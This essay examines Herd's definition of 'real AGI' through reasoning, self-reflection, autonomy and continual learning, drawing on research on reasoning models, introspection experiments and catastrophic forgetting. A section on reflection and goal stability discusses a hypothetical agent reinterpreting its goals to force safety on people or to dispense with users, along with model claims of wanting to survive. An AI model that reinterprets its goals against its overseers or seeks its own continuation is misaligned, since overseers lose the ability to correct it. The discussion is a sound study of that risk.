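Byrnes's criterion is hard to test because figuring something out can look the same as recombining what one has read. Two writers discuss this problem in *Do any humans have the general-intelligence property?*, another online exchange. One could train a model on everything known up to a certain date and see whether it makes the discoveries of the following years. If the period is short, a discovery may only require connecting a fact from physics with one from biology, both of which the model has read but no single person knew. If the period is long, say from 1940 to 2020, almost every human would fail too. One of the writers suggests removing a whole field, such as complexity theory, from the training data and giving the model the problems that led people to invent it. That would address the recombination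 problem, but very few people could invent complexity theory either.

In *"Artificial General Intelligence": an extremely brief FAQ* (2024), which Herd refers to, Byrnes contrasts two pictures of future AI: something like today's systems but better, and something like the arrival of a new intelligent species. The second is close to what Herd means by an entity. In a comment on *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI* (2024), Byrnes also equates AGI with what another writer called digital "beings". A reader of the FAQ objected that the two pictures differ only in degree. The reader argued that a language model given a longer context window, more kinds of input, a robot body and better reasoning will at some point look like a new species, and that the point at which one stops calling it a tool is subjective.

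Byrnes says there is no sharp line, so the objection doesn't refute him. But it does show why a list like Herd's is useful. By Herd's list, a robot body wouldn't bring the model closer to real AGI, while the ability to retain what it learns would.

### From full generality to the four capacities

Why these capacities and not others? In *Real AGI*, Herd argues that they are "(arguably)" implied by fully general intelligence. He gives the argument in a few lines. Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

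1. A fully general intelligence can think about anything with some success, as humans can.
2. Its own thinking is one of the things it can think about, so it is capable of self-reflection.
3. A system that can think about its own thinking can choose and combine its steps of thought to suit the problem, so it can reason deliberately.
4. Some topics did not appear in the system's training, and it can think about them only if it learns while in use.
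5. Learning about a new topic takes information that the system doesn't have. Gathering it "almost requires" goals that the system pursues by itself, so it has autonomy.
6. A system with all these capacities is coherent and goal-directed, so it is an entity.
7. Therefore a fully general intelligence is a real AGI.

It is debatable whether humans can think about every possible subject. One participant in the exchange about the general-intelligence property holds that nearly all of us can, and that we fall short of superintelligence only because our brains have limited computing power and can't rewrite their own instincts. His evidence is that we have never met anything we can't model. He argues that if minds were just bundles of specialised tricks, we would see octopuses succeed by methods we could never understand, and we don't. Someone else replied that we might be smarter than octopuses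 without having reached any upper limit. That seems right, because the comparison shows only that human thinking covers more than an octopus's does.

Herd needs less than this, because he only says "some success", but his argument depends on how much success that means. A chatbot that learns nothing from its conversations can say something sensible about almost any subject, and can deal with a new one if the user pastes a description into the context window. If that is enough, the fourth premise is true only because Herd counts the context window as a kind of learning, and his argument is no reason to require any other kind. If "success" means competence, the fourth premise becomes plausible, since nobody can master a field like tax law without remembering what they read the day before. But then the first premise is false of most people, who would not become competent in every field however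 long they tried.

An intermediate standard would require the system to make progress on any topic it studies, about as well as an ordinary person would. This fits the platypus example and is probably what Herd has in mind. Many people meet this standard, but a system without lasting memory would have trouble doing so.

### Does the definition exclude most people?

Byrnes illustrates general intelligence with examples that hardly any human could match. Besides von Neumann, he mentions an AI that founds companies as skilfully as the most competent human chief executive, and one that builds a business with a billion dollars in yearly revenue. He uses these examples to show how much today's systems can't do, but a reader who takes them as the definition will conclude that general intelligence requires genius. That definition would be strange, because it would exclude most humans, who are the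 standard example of general intelligence.

Herd's list doesn't have this problem. Nearly every adult can think a problem over, notice that they haven't understood something, run their own affairs and learn a new job. People differ enormously in how well they do these things, but the definition requires only that they can do them. The LessWrong entry *General intelligence* makes a similar distinction. Human brains contain a lot that evolved for running, throwing stones and outwitting rivals, so a mind without these abilities could be weaker than ours overall and still highly general. An AI could likewise be a real AGI without being very intelligent.

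Herd himself raises a hard case for this definition in his drafts on learning. Someone with severe damage to the medial temporal lobe, which is needed to form new memories of events, can't remember what happened this morning. But they can still learn a new fact after hearing it several times, and can discuss a wide range of subjects. It would be odd to say that the injury removed their general intelligence, so the definition can't require all four kinds of human learning at full strength. Herd doesn't say what the minimum is.

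### Does the conclusion follow?

Even if we accept the first premise, several of the later steps are weaker than they look. The second step infers that a system can monitor its own thinking from its ability to think about thinking. The platypus example requires a system to notice its own mistakes, but a language model can explain how language models work, and a student can explain how memory works, without doing that.

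The third step is that self-reflection helps reasoning, which is surely true. But a system can trade time for accuracy without reflection. Deep Blue, for example, improved its moves by searching for longer without representing its own thinking. A system may still need reflection to decide sensibly when to make that trade.

Herd himself qualifies the fifth step with "almost". A research team could choose all the questions, run all the experiments and bring the results to an AI to interpret. The AI might then be able to think about anything, while people set the goals and decided what to look for. This would be slow, and the team would often bring the wrong information, which is a good practical reason to give the AI more autonomy. But a practical reason is weaker than an implication, and the difference matters for Herd's purposes because some people hope to build a general AI without goals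 of its own.

The argument fails as a deduction, but it works better as an explanation of why a system that lacked one of the capacities would keep getting stuck. The office of separate programs gets stuck this way, and so would a person who wondered about the platypus but could never ask anyone a question. This is still a decent reason to group the capacities under one name, because people who want a system to handle unfamiliar problems have a motive to add whichever capacity is missing.

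### Capacities that improve one another

Herd's forecast depends on two further claims, which are about engineering rather than the meaning of "general". The first is that the capacities strengthen one another. A system that reasons may take a long time to reach a result, but if it also learns, it can store the result instead of deriving it again. It can also learn better ways of reasoning, which makes the next problem easier to solve.

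Reasoning, reflection, autonomy and learning are each more useful when combined with the others. Suppose a software agent takes an hour to work out why a program crashes on one customer's computer. If it can learn, it will remember the answer when another customer reports the same crash, instead of spending another hour on it. If it can also reflect on how it spent the first hour, it may notice that it could have found the fault in five minutes by reading the error log, and look there first from now on. With some autonomy, it could check other customers' computers for the fault before they crash.

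Herd supports this mainly by analogy with the brain, where he is "pretty sure" that our abilities come from several subsystems working together. In a discussion under *Foom & Doom 1*, one commenter argued that evolution only makes small improvements, so every innovation in the human brain must have been useful by itself when it appeared. Another replied that engineers developed the steam engine step by step from cruder machines, but if you copy a modern one piece by piece, it may not run until you add the last piece. If AI develops as the first commenter says the brain did, an agent with three of Herd's four capacities should already be very useful, but if building AI is more like copying the engine, such an agent might look disappointing until shortly before it became impressive.

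The second claim is that the missing capacities are fairly easy to add to a language model, at least compared with developing the model itself. In 2023 Herd wrote that one could probably "bolt on" agency and self-teaching. He also suggested that a fixed decision tree of scripted prompts could organise a model's abilities into active understanding, perhaps once GPT-5 or GPT-6 arrived.

### The dispute over integration

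The first commenter on *Real AGI* thought integrating all these abilities would be much harder than building a language model, and asked why it should be easier. Herd replied that the language model provides most of what each ability requires. OpenAI had released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, the day before the post appeared, and Herd took it as proof that reasoning was straightforward once models had reached the level of GPT-4. He said that reflection merely requires letting the system apply its intelligence to itself, and may not deserve to be a separate item. He also said that models already choose subgoals and only need to get better at it.

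He was less convincing on learning because readers couldn't check his claims. He had an idea for better episodic memory but kept it to himself to avoid speeding up AI development, and he mentioned inside information that another kind of learning was working very well in one project. He then asked whether anyone could be sure he was wrong. That doubt is a fair reason to prepare for the possibility that he was right, but it isn't evidence that adding these capacities is easy.

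Another commenter objected that connecting AI subsystems is harder than Herd implied, because the only approach that has ever worked is training with few assumptions about structure. He argued that the connections would therefore have to be learned, that learning them would be the bottleneck, and that a single system trained "in a somewhat clever way" might well reach AGI first.

Herd had worked on two large projects that tried to join the components of a cognitive architecture, and he agreed that it had been "a nightmare". He thought language models changed the situation because a component with general intelligence is much better at controlling other components and making sense of what they return. A third participant pointed to the recent success of language models in controlling robots, which had always been difficult. Herd said that by "easy" he meant something that could happen within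 five years. The objector still disagreed, saying that agency is not "sequence prediction + a few hacks". He doubted that language model agents were useful for anything, and Herd said he wasn't convinced that they were useful yet either.

Later developments partly support each of them. On reasoning, the objector was right about the method, since OpenAI trained o1 to organise its own steps instead of writing a decision tree of prompts for it. But learning the connections was not much of a bottleneck. GPT-5, released in August 2025, could decide for itself whether a question needed long thought. Before that, as *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* (2025) mentions, users had to decide this themselves by selecting a reasoning model such as o3.

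In experiments with harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol did much better once OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning, so a simple connection between memory and reasoning was enough, as Herd would have expected. But the strategy built into the Duke harness helped on one game and was useless on another. These cases suggest that people can design how information moves between parts of a system, but the system has to learn for itself how to use that information. Two experiments on one benchmark are weak evidence for a general rule, but the rule would explain why both sides of the dispute could find examples.

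Learning has advanced more slowly than reasoning. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* names memory and continuous learning among the functions that AI still seemed to lack, with "judgement" and "insight" as further possibilities, but adds that all of these are debatable because ChatGPT does have a form of memory. *AGI is Here*, a post from February 2026, concludes that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 are AGI. Its criteria are novel reasoning, planning, achieving goals (including goals the system sets itself) and the flexibility to attempt most human tasks, and it treats only the last as open to real debate. Each post records one person's impressions. The criteria in *AGI is Here* include reasoning and something like autonomy from Herd's list, but not reflection or learning from experience, so someone could accept everything the post says about the two models and still deny that they are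 real AGI.

Byrnes accepts a definition very like Herd's but rejects his forecast. He doubts that researchers can reach AGI by adding more of the brain's components to language models. He thinks that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, runs a powerful learning algorithm that nobody has yet worked out, and that the other components are either irrelevant to language models or already familiar to the people who build them. He therefore expects AGI to come from a different kind of AI, which he still described as a qualitatively different next generation in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* (2026). If he is right, better memory features will make language model agents more useful but won't produce the kind of learning that people do. Herd's five-year forecast runs until September 2029, so its timing may still prove correct.

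## Deliberate reasoning and self-reflection

Herd defines reasoning as trading thinking time for accuracy. This suggests a simple test, which is to give a system more time on the same question and see whether its answers improve. More time rarely helps someone name the capital of Mongolia if they never learned it, and fast responses such as recognising a friend's face don't depend on it. But most people calculate 347 × 28 far more accurately with a minute and a pencil than in one second.

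Psychologists often call fast, habitual thinking System 1 and slow, controlled thinking System 2. Herd's essay *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025) gives the rule of thumb that we have used System 2 if we would say "I thought about it".

A system can reach the same answer by recall or by deliberate reasoning. A chess grandmaster recalls the usual reply in a familiar opening but has to calculate in a strange position, and an onlooker who sees only the move can't tell which happened. Burnell and colleagues face this problem because they exclude automatic pattern matching from reasoning but otherwise judge a system only by what it accomplishes. Varying the time allowed partly separates the two, because extra time does little to improve recall. But a memorised routine such as long division also takes time, so the problems must also be new to the system.

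### From written steps to reasoning models

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token, or small piece of text, that it produces, so writing out intermediate steps gives it more calculation and a place to keep the results. To answer 347 × 28 straight away, it has to do the whole multiplication while producing the few tokens of the answer. If it first writes 347 × 20 = 6,940 and 347 × 8 = 2,776, both results are in its context window and it only has to add them.

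In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google measured how much writing out the steps helps a large language model solve problems. They gave the model PaLM a few solved examples before each question in a set of school arithmetic problems. When the examples contained only answers, PaLM got 18 percent of the questions right. When the examples also contained the steps, PaLM, with the same weights, wrote out steps of its own and got 57 percent right.

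OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, or training by reward. In outline, the model writes a long chain of thought about a problem whose answer a computer can check, and training then changes the weights so that chains leading to right answers become more likely. The reward comes at the end but affects the whole chain, as Herd explains, so nobody has to grade each step. Habits such as checking a result or abandoning a bad approach become more common if they tend to lead to right answers.

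OpenAI's o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, up from 12 percent for the company's earlier model GPT-4o. In the discussion under *Real AGI*, Herd cited a 70 percent reduction in error, which matches the fall in the error rate from 88 to 26 percent. He didn't think o1 would quite lead to real AGI, but he expected it to come close.

Like Deep Blue, a language model can become more accurate by spending more time on a problem, without examining its own thinking. When o1 answered each problem 64 times and OpenAI took the most common answer, the score rose to 83 percent. If each of five independent attempts has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 68 percent of the time, even if all the wrong attempts agree. If each attempt has only a 40 percent chance, the majority will be right about 32 percent of the time.

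In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues plotted accuracy against thinking time. They controlled how long an open reasoning model thought by cutting it off early or by adding the word "Wait" when it was about to stop. Accuracy rose with thinking time. On the 2024 edition of the same olympiad exam, adding "Wait" raised the score from 50 to 57 percent before the gain levelled off. That is only two more problems out of 30, but only the thinking time changed, not the weights, so the experiment isolates what Herd's definition is about. The effect can be much larger in recent models. GPT-6 Astra's score in the Standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 more than tripled when it went from a little reasoning to the maximum.

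Longer thinking also gives a system more chances to make mistakes. If each step is right 99 percent of the time, a chain of 100 steps is entirely right only 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If the system corrects half of its mistakes, the figure rises to 61 percent. A system that can't notice its mistakes will therefore get less out of long thought, which is a good reason to connect reasoning with self-reflection, as Herd does.

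### The parts of self-reflection

Self-reflection means representing, monitoring and adjusting one's own thinking. Burnell and colleagues call these abilities metacognitive knowledge, monitoring and control. A student revising for an exam uses all three when she knows that she is weak on organic chemistry, notices a slip in a calculation, and starts testing herself because rereading her notes isn't working. She can also report what is going on in her mind, for example that a song keeps distracting her, and researchers have asked whether language models have similar access to their internal states. A system may have some of these abilities without the others, so each needs to be tested separately.

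None of them settles whether a system is conscious, that is, whether it feels like anything to be that system. For example, a program that estimates its own rounding error monitors its own work, but few people would call it conscious.

Fluent talk about oneself is also poor evidence of self-reflection. Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that models train on text that includes demonstrations of introspection, so they can imitate it whether or not they can introspect. In earlier work, he and other researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the approximate sum while another computed its last digit. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

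### Knowing what one knows

A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic compared the probabilities that models gave to multiple-choice answers with how often those answers were right. Larger models were fairly well calibrated when the questions had a suitable format. The researchers could also train models to predict whether they would know an answer.

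Post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text-predicting model into an assistant, can worsen calibration, or how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI measured the average gap between the two on multiple-choice exam questions. The gap was 0.7 percentage points before post-training and 7.4 points after.

A system that knows its limits may still not act on that knowledge. In September 2025 OpenAI compared two small reasoning models on short factual questions. o4-mini answered 24 percent correctly and gpt-5-thinking-mini 22 percent, so they appeared to know about the same amount. But o4-mini almost never declined to answer and was wrong on 75 percent of the questions, while gpt-5-thinking-mini, the newer model, declined 52 percent and was wrong on 26 percent. OpenAI blames tests that give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know".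 Under that rule, guessing raises the expected score whenever there is any chance of being right. If a wrong answer lost as many points as a right one gained, guessing would raise the expected score only above 50 percent confidence. A confident mistake may therefore come from the incentives in training rather than a lack of self-knowledge.

A system can be well calibrated without looking into its own memory. Lindsey describes a case study in which a model used one mechanism to judge whether it knew about a person or thing and another to retrieve the facts. Such a model could rely on signs like how famous a name is, much as someone may know they are bad at dates without trying to remember any.

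Experiments on self-prediction are ambiguous for a similar reason. Felix Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations did better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour. Siyuan Song and colleagues objected that models are generally good at predicting similar models, and that a model is most similar to itself. Lindsey concludes that models benefit from privileged access to the concepts they have learned, but that this doesn't show explicit awareness of their own processing.

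### Finding one's own mistakes

In a typical experiment on self-correction, a model answers a question, is asked to look for problems in its answer, and then answers again without being told whether it was right. Jie Huang and colleagues tried this in 2023 and found that reviewing made the answers less accurate. GPT-4's accuracy on school arithmetic problems fell from 95.5 percent to 91.5 percent after one review and 89 percent after two. On common-sense questions, one review reduced GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8 percent to 38.1 percent. Some earlier studies had reported improvements, but they had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising.

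A little algebra shows why it is hard for a good model to improve by reviewing its work. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, c the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and h the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × h

If a model's initial answers are 95.5 percent correct and reviewing them spoils only 1 percent of the right ones, it has to correct 21 percent of the wrong ones to keep its accuracy from falling. An instruction to look for problems also suggests that there are some, so the model needs to judge when to leave an answer alone.

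Training can improve this judgement. In 2024 Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind rewarded the model Gemini 1.5 Flash for improving on its first attempts at competition mathematics. Its second attempts had been 11.2 percentage points less accurate than its first, but after this training they were 4.4 points more accurate. Reasoning models make similar corrections within a single chain of thought. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero mainly by rewarding right answers, and the model began to stop and reconsider its approach, although this training included no worked examples of doing so. The poor results of 2023 are therefore not a reliable indication of what current models can do.

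R1-Zero also changes strategy when it reconsiders, but a system can change strategy without representing its own thinking. At GPT-5's launch, for example, a separate router determined when the system would think for longer, and the router only had to recognise hard questions.

### Planting a thought in a model

Lindsey's experiments, which Anthropic first published in 2025, test a model's access to its internal states by changing those states and asking the model about them. Each layer of a model's network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that represent what the model is processing. Lindsey recorded the activations of Claude models when he asked them to talk about a particular word, then subtracted the average activations for other words. This left a pattern that represented the word's concept. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, added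 the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

To succeed, the model had to say yes and then name the concept. The yes had to come before any mention of the concept, because otherwise the model could have worked out the answer from its own words. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the released models reported no injected thoughts. Injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions whose right answer was no.

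Most attempts failed, some of them oddly. After an injection of the concept "ocean", the model denied detecting anything, but the concept had clearly affected its reply, which included the sentence "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

Lindsey requires four things of an introspective report. The report must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state it describes, and that influence must run inside the model rather than through its earlier output. The model must also have registered that it is in the state, not just be in it. If an injection makes the word "love" more likely, a model that has begun the sentence "I am thinking about" may finish it with "love" without having registered anything. Answering yes to a question about unusual thoughts seems to require more than this, but Lindsey acknowledges that such an answer is indirect evidence for the last requirement.

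He also tested whether models use their internal states to recognise their own words. He asked a model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but forced it to answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say this, the model usually said it was an accident. If he had injected "bread" into its activations before the forced answer, it was more likely to accept the word as intended and make up a reason for having thought of it. The model was apparently checking the word against its earlier activations as well as the text, so one reply can contain both a real internal check and an invented explanation.

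### Noticing without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in about 4 to 54 percent of coherent trials and named the right concept in about 1 to 14 percent. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but only 30 Qwen trials and 50 Llama trials tested this. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it was "apple" 74.8 percent of the time.

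Lederman and Mahowald think the models detect that something is unusual but have no reliable access to what it is. The injection itself pushes them towards the right word, and when this isn't enough they guess something common and concrete. Two further experiments support this. Putting the concept word into the model's earlier reply improved naming more than detection, and stopping the injection before the model answered made it name the concept correctly much less often.

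The answers to the control questions are a reason for caution even about detection. At many layers, injections made Qwen as likely to report an injected thought in another model as in itself. At one of the better settings, it answered yes 29 percent of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16 percent of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injected thoughts more often than that, so it did detect some of them, but at other layers the detection figures may mostly reflect a tendency to say yes to such questions.

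*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, detects the injection. Soon after the injection, certain features of the network respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress later features that would otherwise make the model answer "No". Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's account.

The same study found that detection comes from post-training. Before that stage, Gemma reported an injection about 40 percent of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo, another open model, the ability appeared only after training that contrasted preferred answers with rejected ones. Training on the preferred answers alone didn't produce it. Post-training also seems to hide part of the ability by teaching models to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the pattern of activity associated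 with refusals, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false reports rose from zero to 7.3 percent. Since post-training made GPT-4's calibration worse, the same stage of training can improve one kind of self-reflection and harm another.

Researchers can also train the ability directly. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), a model with only 7 billion parameters learned to report injected concepts that did not appear in its training. But the results depend heavily on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a document about introspection reduced a Llama model's accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent, whereas such information helped a Qwen model. *Latent Introspection* also cites a critique which found that models can't reliably distinguish an injection from a matching change in their input. This suggests that the models have a general ability to detect anomalies,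 not necessarily one specific to their own states.

Such a detector could still be useful, just as a car's warning light is useful without identifying the fault. These experiments do not show whether models use the signal to correct themselves in ordinary work. The test with "bread" comes closest to showing this, but the experimenter had forced that word on the model.

People may not be much better at introspection. Lederman and Mahowald compare their result to an influential account by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which people notice that something unusual has happened in their thinking and then make up an explanation. If that account is right, a definition of AGI that required accurate knowledge of one's own mental processes would exclude most humans.

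### Studying oneself from the outside

Herd's argument from full generality assumes that a system able to think about anything can also reflect on itself. Suppose a model has read every published paper on language models, including those about its own design. It could learn that models like it make mistakes in long calculations, and decide to use a calculator. Burnell and colleagues allow that metacognitive knowledge might be a special case of knowledge about the world. A system can acquire this part of self-reflection by studying itself as an outsider would.

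The model can't learn from the papers whether it has made a mistake in the proof it is writing now, just as a cardiologist who has read everything about hearts still has to take her own pulse. Lindsey similarly points out that a model can correctly call itself a transformer, the standard design for language models, because it learned to in training, without having inspected anything.

A system can also learn about itself from outside evidence, as a cardiologist can take her own pulse with an instrument. A reasoning model can reread its chain of thought, and a harness could supply records of its past failures or even measurements of its activations. Lindsey doesn't count what a model infers from its own output as introspection, which makes sense given what he is testing. Herd, however, values reflection in *Sapience, understanding, and “AGI”* because it lets a system use its intelligence to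 improve its own ways of thinking. Outside evidence is enough for this if it concerns the present case and arrives in time to be useful.

A general system can therefore learn about its own kind of mind, but to monitor itself, it also needs current information about itself and the skill to use that information. The self-correction experiments show that this skill doesn't come automatically with intelligence, which is a reason to keep reflection as a separate item on Herd's list, despite his doubts.

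### Reflection and the stability of goals

Herd also thinks reflection matters because it could change what a system tries to do. His 2025 essay imagines "SuperClaude", a helpful and well-behaved agent that works on long tasks. After finishing a subgoal, the agent asks why it pursued that subgoal and traces the reason back to the user's request. It might then ask why it follows users' requests at all. Its developers have trained it to think carefully about goals and clarify them, and Herd sees no sharp line that would stop it from doing the same with its most basic goals.

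Such reflection could make goals more stable. An agent that wants both to make paperclips and to collect stamps can't put all its effort into both. Once it realises that its goals compete and that one might later displace another, it has a reason to decide which matter most and protect them. Herd compares this to a liquid becoming solid. The change would help keep the agent safe if its goals are good at that point, but would make bad goals harder to correct.

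An agent that wants to fix its goals permanently should first work out what they are, and doing so could lead it to reinterpret them. A language model's goals are implicit in its weights, and neither the model nor its developers can be confident what they are. SuperClaude might conclude that being harmless means forcing people to be safe, or that it can supply its own instructions and doesn't need users. It might also consider what its goals would imply if it ran the world, a situation far from anything in its training. Herd once hoped that an agent would stabilise the goals its developers had given it before it began to question them. He now thinks it is unlikely to happen in that order unless someone arranges it.

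One objection is that questioning a goal doesn't help to achieve it. An agent that wants to fetch coffee won't succeed by deciding to want something else. Herd agrees, but replies that misunderstanding a goal also makes it harder to achieve, so an agent has reason to clarify what it wants. This explains why an agent might examine its goals, but not why it would arrive at worse ones. Someone who thinks hard about what a friend meant by a request usually ends up closer to the friend's meaning. Herd answers that human values rest on brain mechanisms for empathy and social reward, which keep working however much we reason, and that language models have nothing equivalent.

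He doesn't expect ordinary training to prevent the problem. Reinforcement learning penalises a model for abandoning a task halfway, but this pressure weakens once the model rarely abandons tasks. Training would then keep the model from changing goals in the situations it covers, but leave little margin of safety in new ones.

There is very little evidence on whether or how models' goals change when they reason about them. By September 2025, Herd had found no experiments that tested this directly. Herd notes that some versions of GPT-4o fairly often claimed to be conscious and to want to survive, but users' questions had prompted these claims, and a model's account of its goals is no more reliable than its account of how it adds. When Herd led Claude Opus 4.1 through a long conversation about its goals, it raised the idea of preventing its future self from reinterpreting them. He treats this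 as an anecdote and proposes experiments in which researchers use a second model to ask leading questions and measure changes in behaviour as well as in stated beliefs.

A change of goals must also last to matter much. A model that loses its conclusions when a conversation ends will start the next one with the goals its weights imply. Herd's scenario therefore depends on some lasting memory, though a little might be enough, since the agent would have to reach the conclusion only once.

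## Continual learning

A system learns continually if it acquires new knowledge and skills from experience while people are using it, and keeps them. In *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues add that it should be able to refine what it already knows.

Suppose a company uses a language model agent as its bookkeeper, and one supplier always puts the tax on the wrong line of its invoices. Training before release can't have taught the model this, because nobody outside the company knows it. If a manager types it into the context window, the agent will handle the invoices correctly until that conversation ends. She can also write it in a manual that the agent searches, but then she has done the learning and the agent only looks up the result. The agent has learned continually if it discovers the supplier's habit on Monday and allows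 for it on Friday without anyone reminding it.

*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines continual learning by whether a change in the system persists. Thinking for longer may improve the answer to one question, but it leaves the system as it was. Learning in use changes the weights, or a file outside them, in a way that affects later answers. The change need not be quick or general. An agent that notices a pattern only after a thousand faulty invoices, and then misses the same fault in another supplier's invoices, still learns continually, though it would do badly on Chollet's measure.

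People disagree about how much the lack of this ability holds AI back. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called it a "huge huge problem" and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed, but Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, did not. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) points out that companies train models before release to use web browsers and build financial models in Excel, which he thinks would make little sense if the models were close to learning as people do. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because even if models learned well, training a common skill once and copying it would be cheaper than having every copy learn it at work. But training before release can't teach a model details specific to one workplace, such as those of the supplier's invoices.

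### Herd's four forms of learning

Working memory, the first of Herd's four human forms of learning, holds what a person is currently thinking about, such as a phone number while dialling it. Its nearest equivalent in an agent is the context window. In a draft he posted under *Real AGI*, Herd argues that both are limited less by how much they can hold than by how much the person or agent can usefully retrieve. Laboratory tests often put human capacity at about four items, but they reuse the same few colours or numbers, so earlier items interfere with later ones. People reading a text seem to keep track of far more. Models similarly use some parts of a long context better than others. Working memory is an odd form of learning because it keeps nothing for long, and Herd concedes in another draft that accumulating context "isn't quite learning".

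Semantic memory contains general facts, such as what an invoice is, without any record of when one learned them. Herd groups it with habits because both build up through repetition. An agent would have something similar if its developers kept training its weights on examples from its use, for instance by adding every user's correction to the next training run. But if that run is six months away, the agent will keep making the mistakes users have corrected until then.

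Episodic memory records a particular event after a single exposure, such as the phone call in which the supplier explained its invoices. Agents usually imitate it by storing text. Software converts each stored passage and the current question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then fetches the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. This can miss a relevant passage that doesn't resemble the question. For example, an agent investigating a gap in the tax account might not retrieve a note about the layout of one supplier's invoices. Still, GPT-4o guessed which details about a user were worth saving, and Herd found this fairly useful.

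The last form is reinforcement learning, in which the brain uses dopamine to learn what led to a reward, or to a situation that usually comes before one. Developers could train an agent in a similar way while it is in use, with ratings from users or scores from another model as the reward. OpenAI also trained o1 by reinforcement learning, but did so before releasing it, so o1 wasn't learning during use.

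### Why new training overwrites old knowledge

Changing a model's weights is the most direct way to make learning last, but it tends to damage what the model already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. This happens because the same weights store many pieces of knowledge. A model with only two weights, w₁ and w₂, can illustrate this. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

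1. The model has learned that the right answer to (1, 1) is 2, and both its weights are 1.
2. It now has to learn that the right answer to (1, 0) is 3. Its current answer is 1.
3. Training changes each weight in proportion to its part in the error. The second input is 0, so only w₁ changes, from 1 to 3.
4. The model now answers (1, 0) correctly, but its answer to (1, 1) has become 4.

The model could have stored both facts, because the weights 3 and −1 give both right answers. Training missed these weights because it used only the new example. Training on both examples would have found them. This method, called replay, works for large models too, but a language model's old examples include much of the internet and data from several later stages of training, and the amount to replay grows as the model learns more.

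Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, measured the damage in a model with 1.3 billion weights. They taught it 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, filling each training step with paraphrases of a single fact, and then tested it on a separate set of factual questions. After full finetuning, which can change every weight, its score on those questions had dropped by 89 percent.

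A popular alternative called LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small module whose output the model adds to theirs. For a table of 2,048 by 2,048 weights, or about 4.2 million numbers, a typical module has about 131,000. The score still dropped by 71 percent, because the module also affected the model's answers to questions unrelated to the new facts. Developers can undo the damage by removing the module, but the model then loses the new facts.

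With the method that Lin and colleagues propose, the score dropped by only 11 percent, and the model learned at least as many of the new facts. They replaced part of one layer with a pool of a million memory slots, of which the model uses only a few for each token. For each fact, they changed only the 500 slots that the fact used unusually heavily, according to this score:

slot score = share of use on the new fact × log[(B + 1) ÷ (b + 1)]

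Here B is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison, which was 1,000, and b is the number in which the model used the slot. For a slot that the model used in only 9 batches, the logarithm is about 4.6. A slot that it used in all 1,000 scores zero, because log(1,001 ÷ 1,001) = 0, so training doesn't change it. This protects slots with general uses, such as getting the grammar right.

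Later tests partly confirm the result. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) taught medical exam questions to a model with half a billion weights. The sparse method raised its score by 2.5 percentage points and changed its general abilities by only about one point, while LoRA and full finetuning taught it more but did more damage. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), full finetuning on new facts taught the model little and badly damaged its reasoning on school arithmetic problems, so learning facts can harm skills as well as the memory of other facts.

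These were small models, and the largest ones may behave differently. Hou and colleagues describe one study in which forgetting got worse as models grew from 1 to 7 billion weights, and another in which some of the apparent loss was recoverable because the model still had the knowledge but no longer applied it to the task. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital. He has an interest in making this claim because he has founded a company to build agents that learn continually.

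### Scarce and unreliable experience

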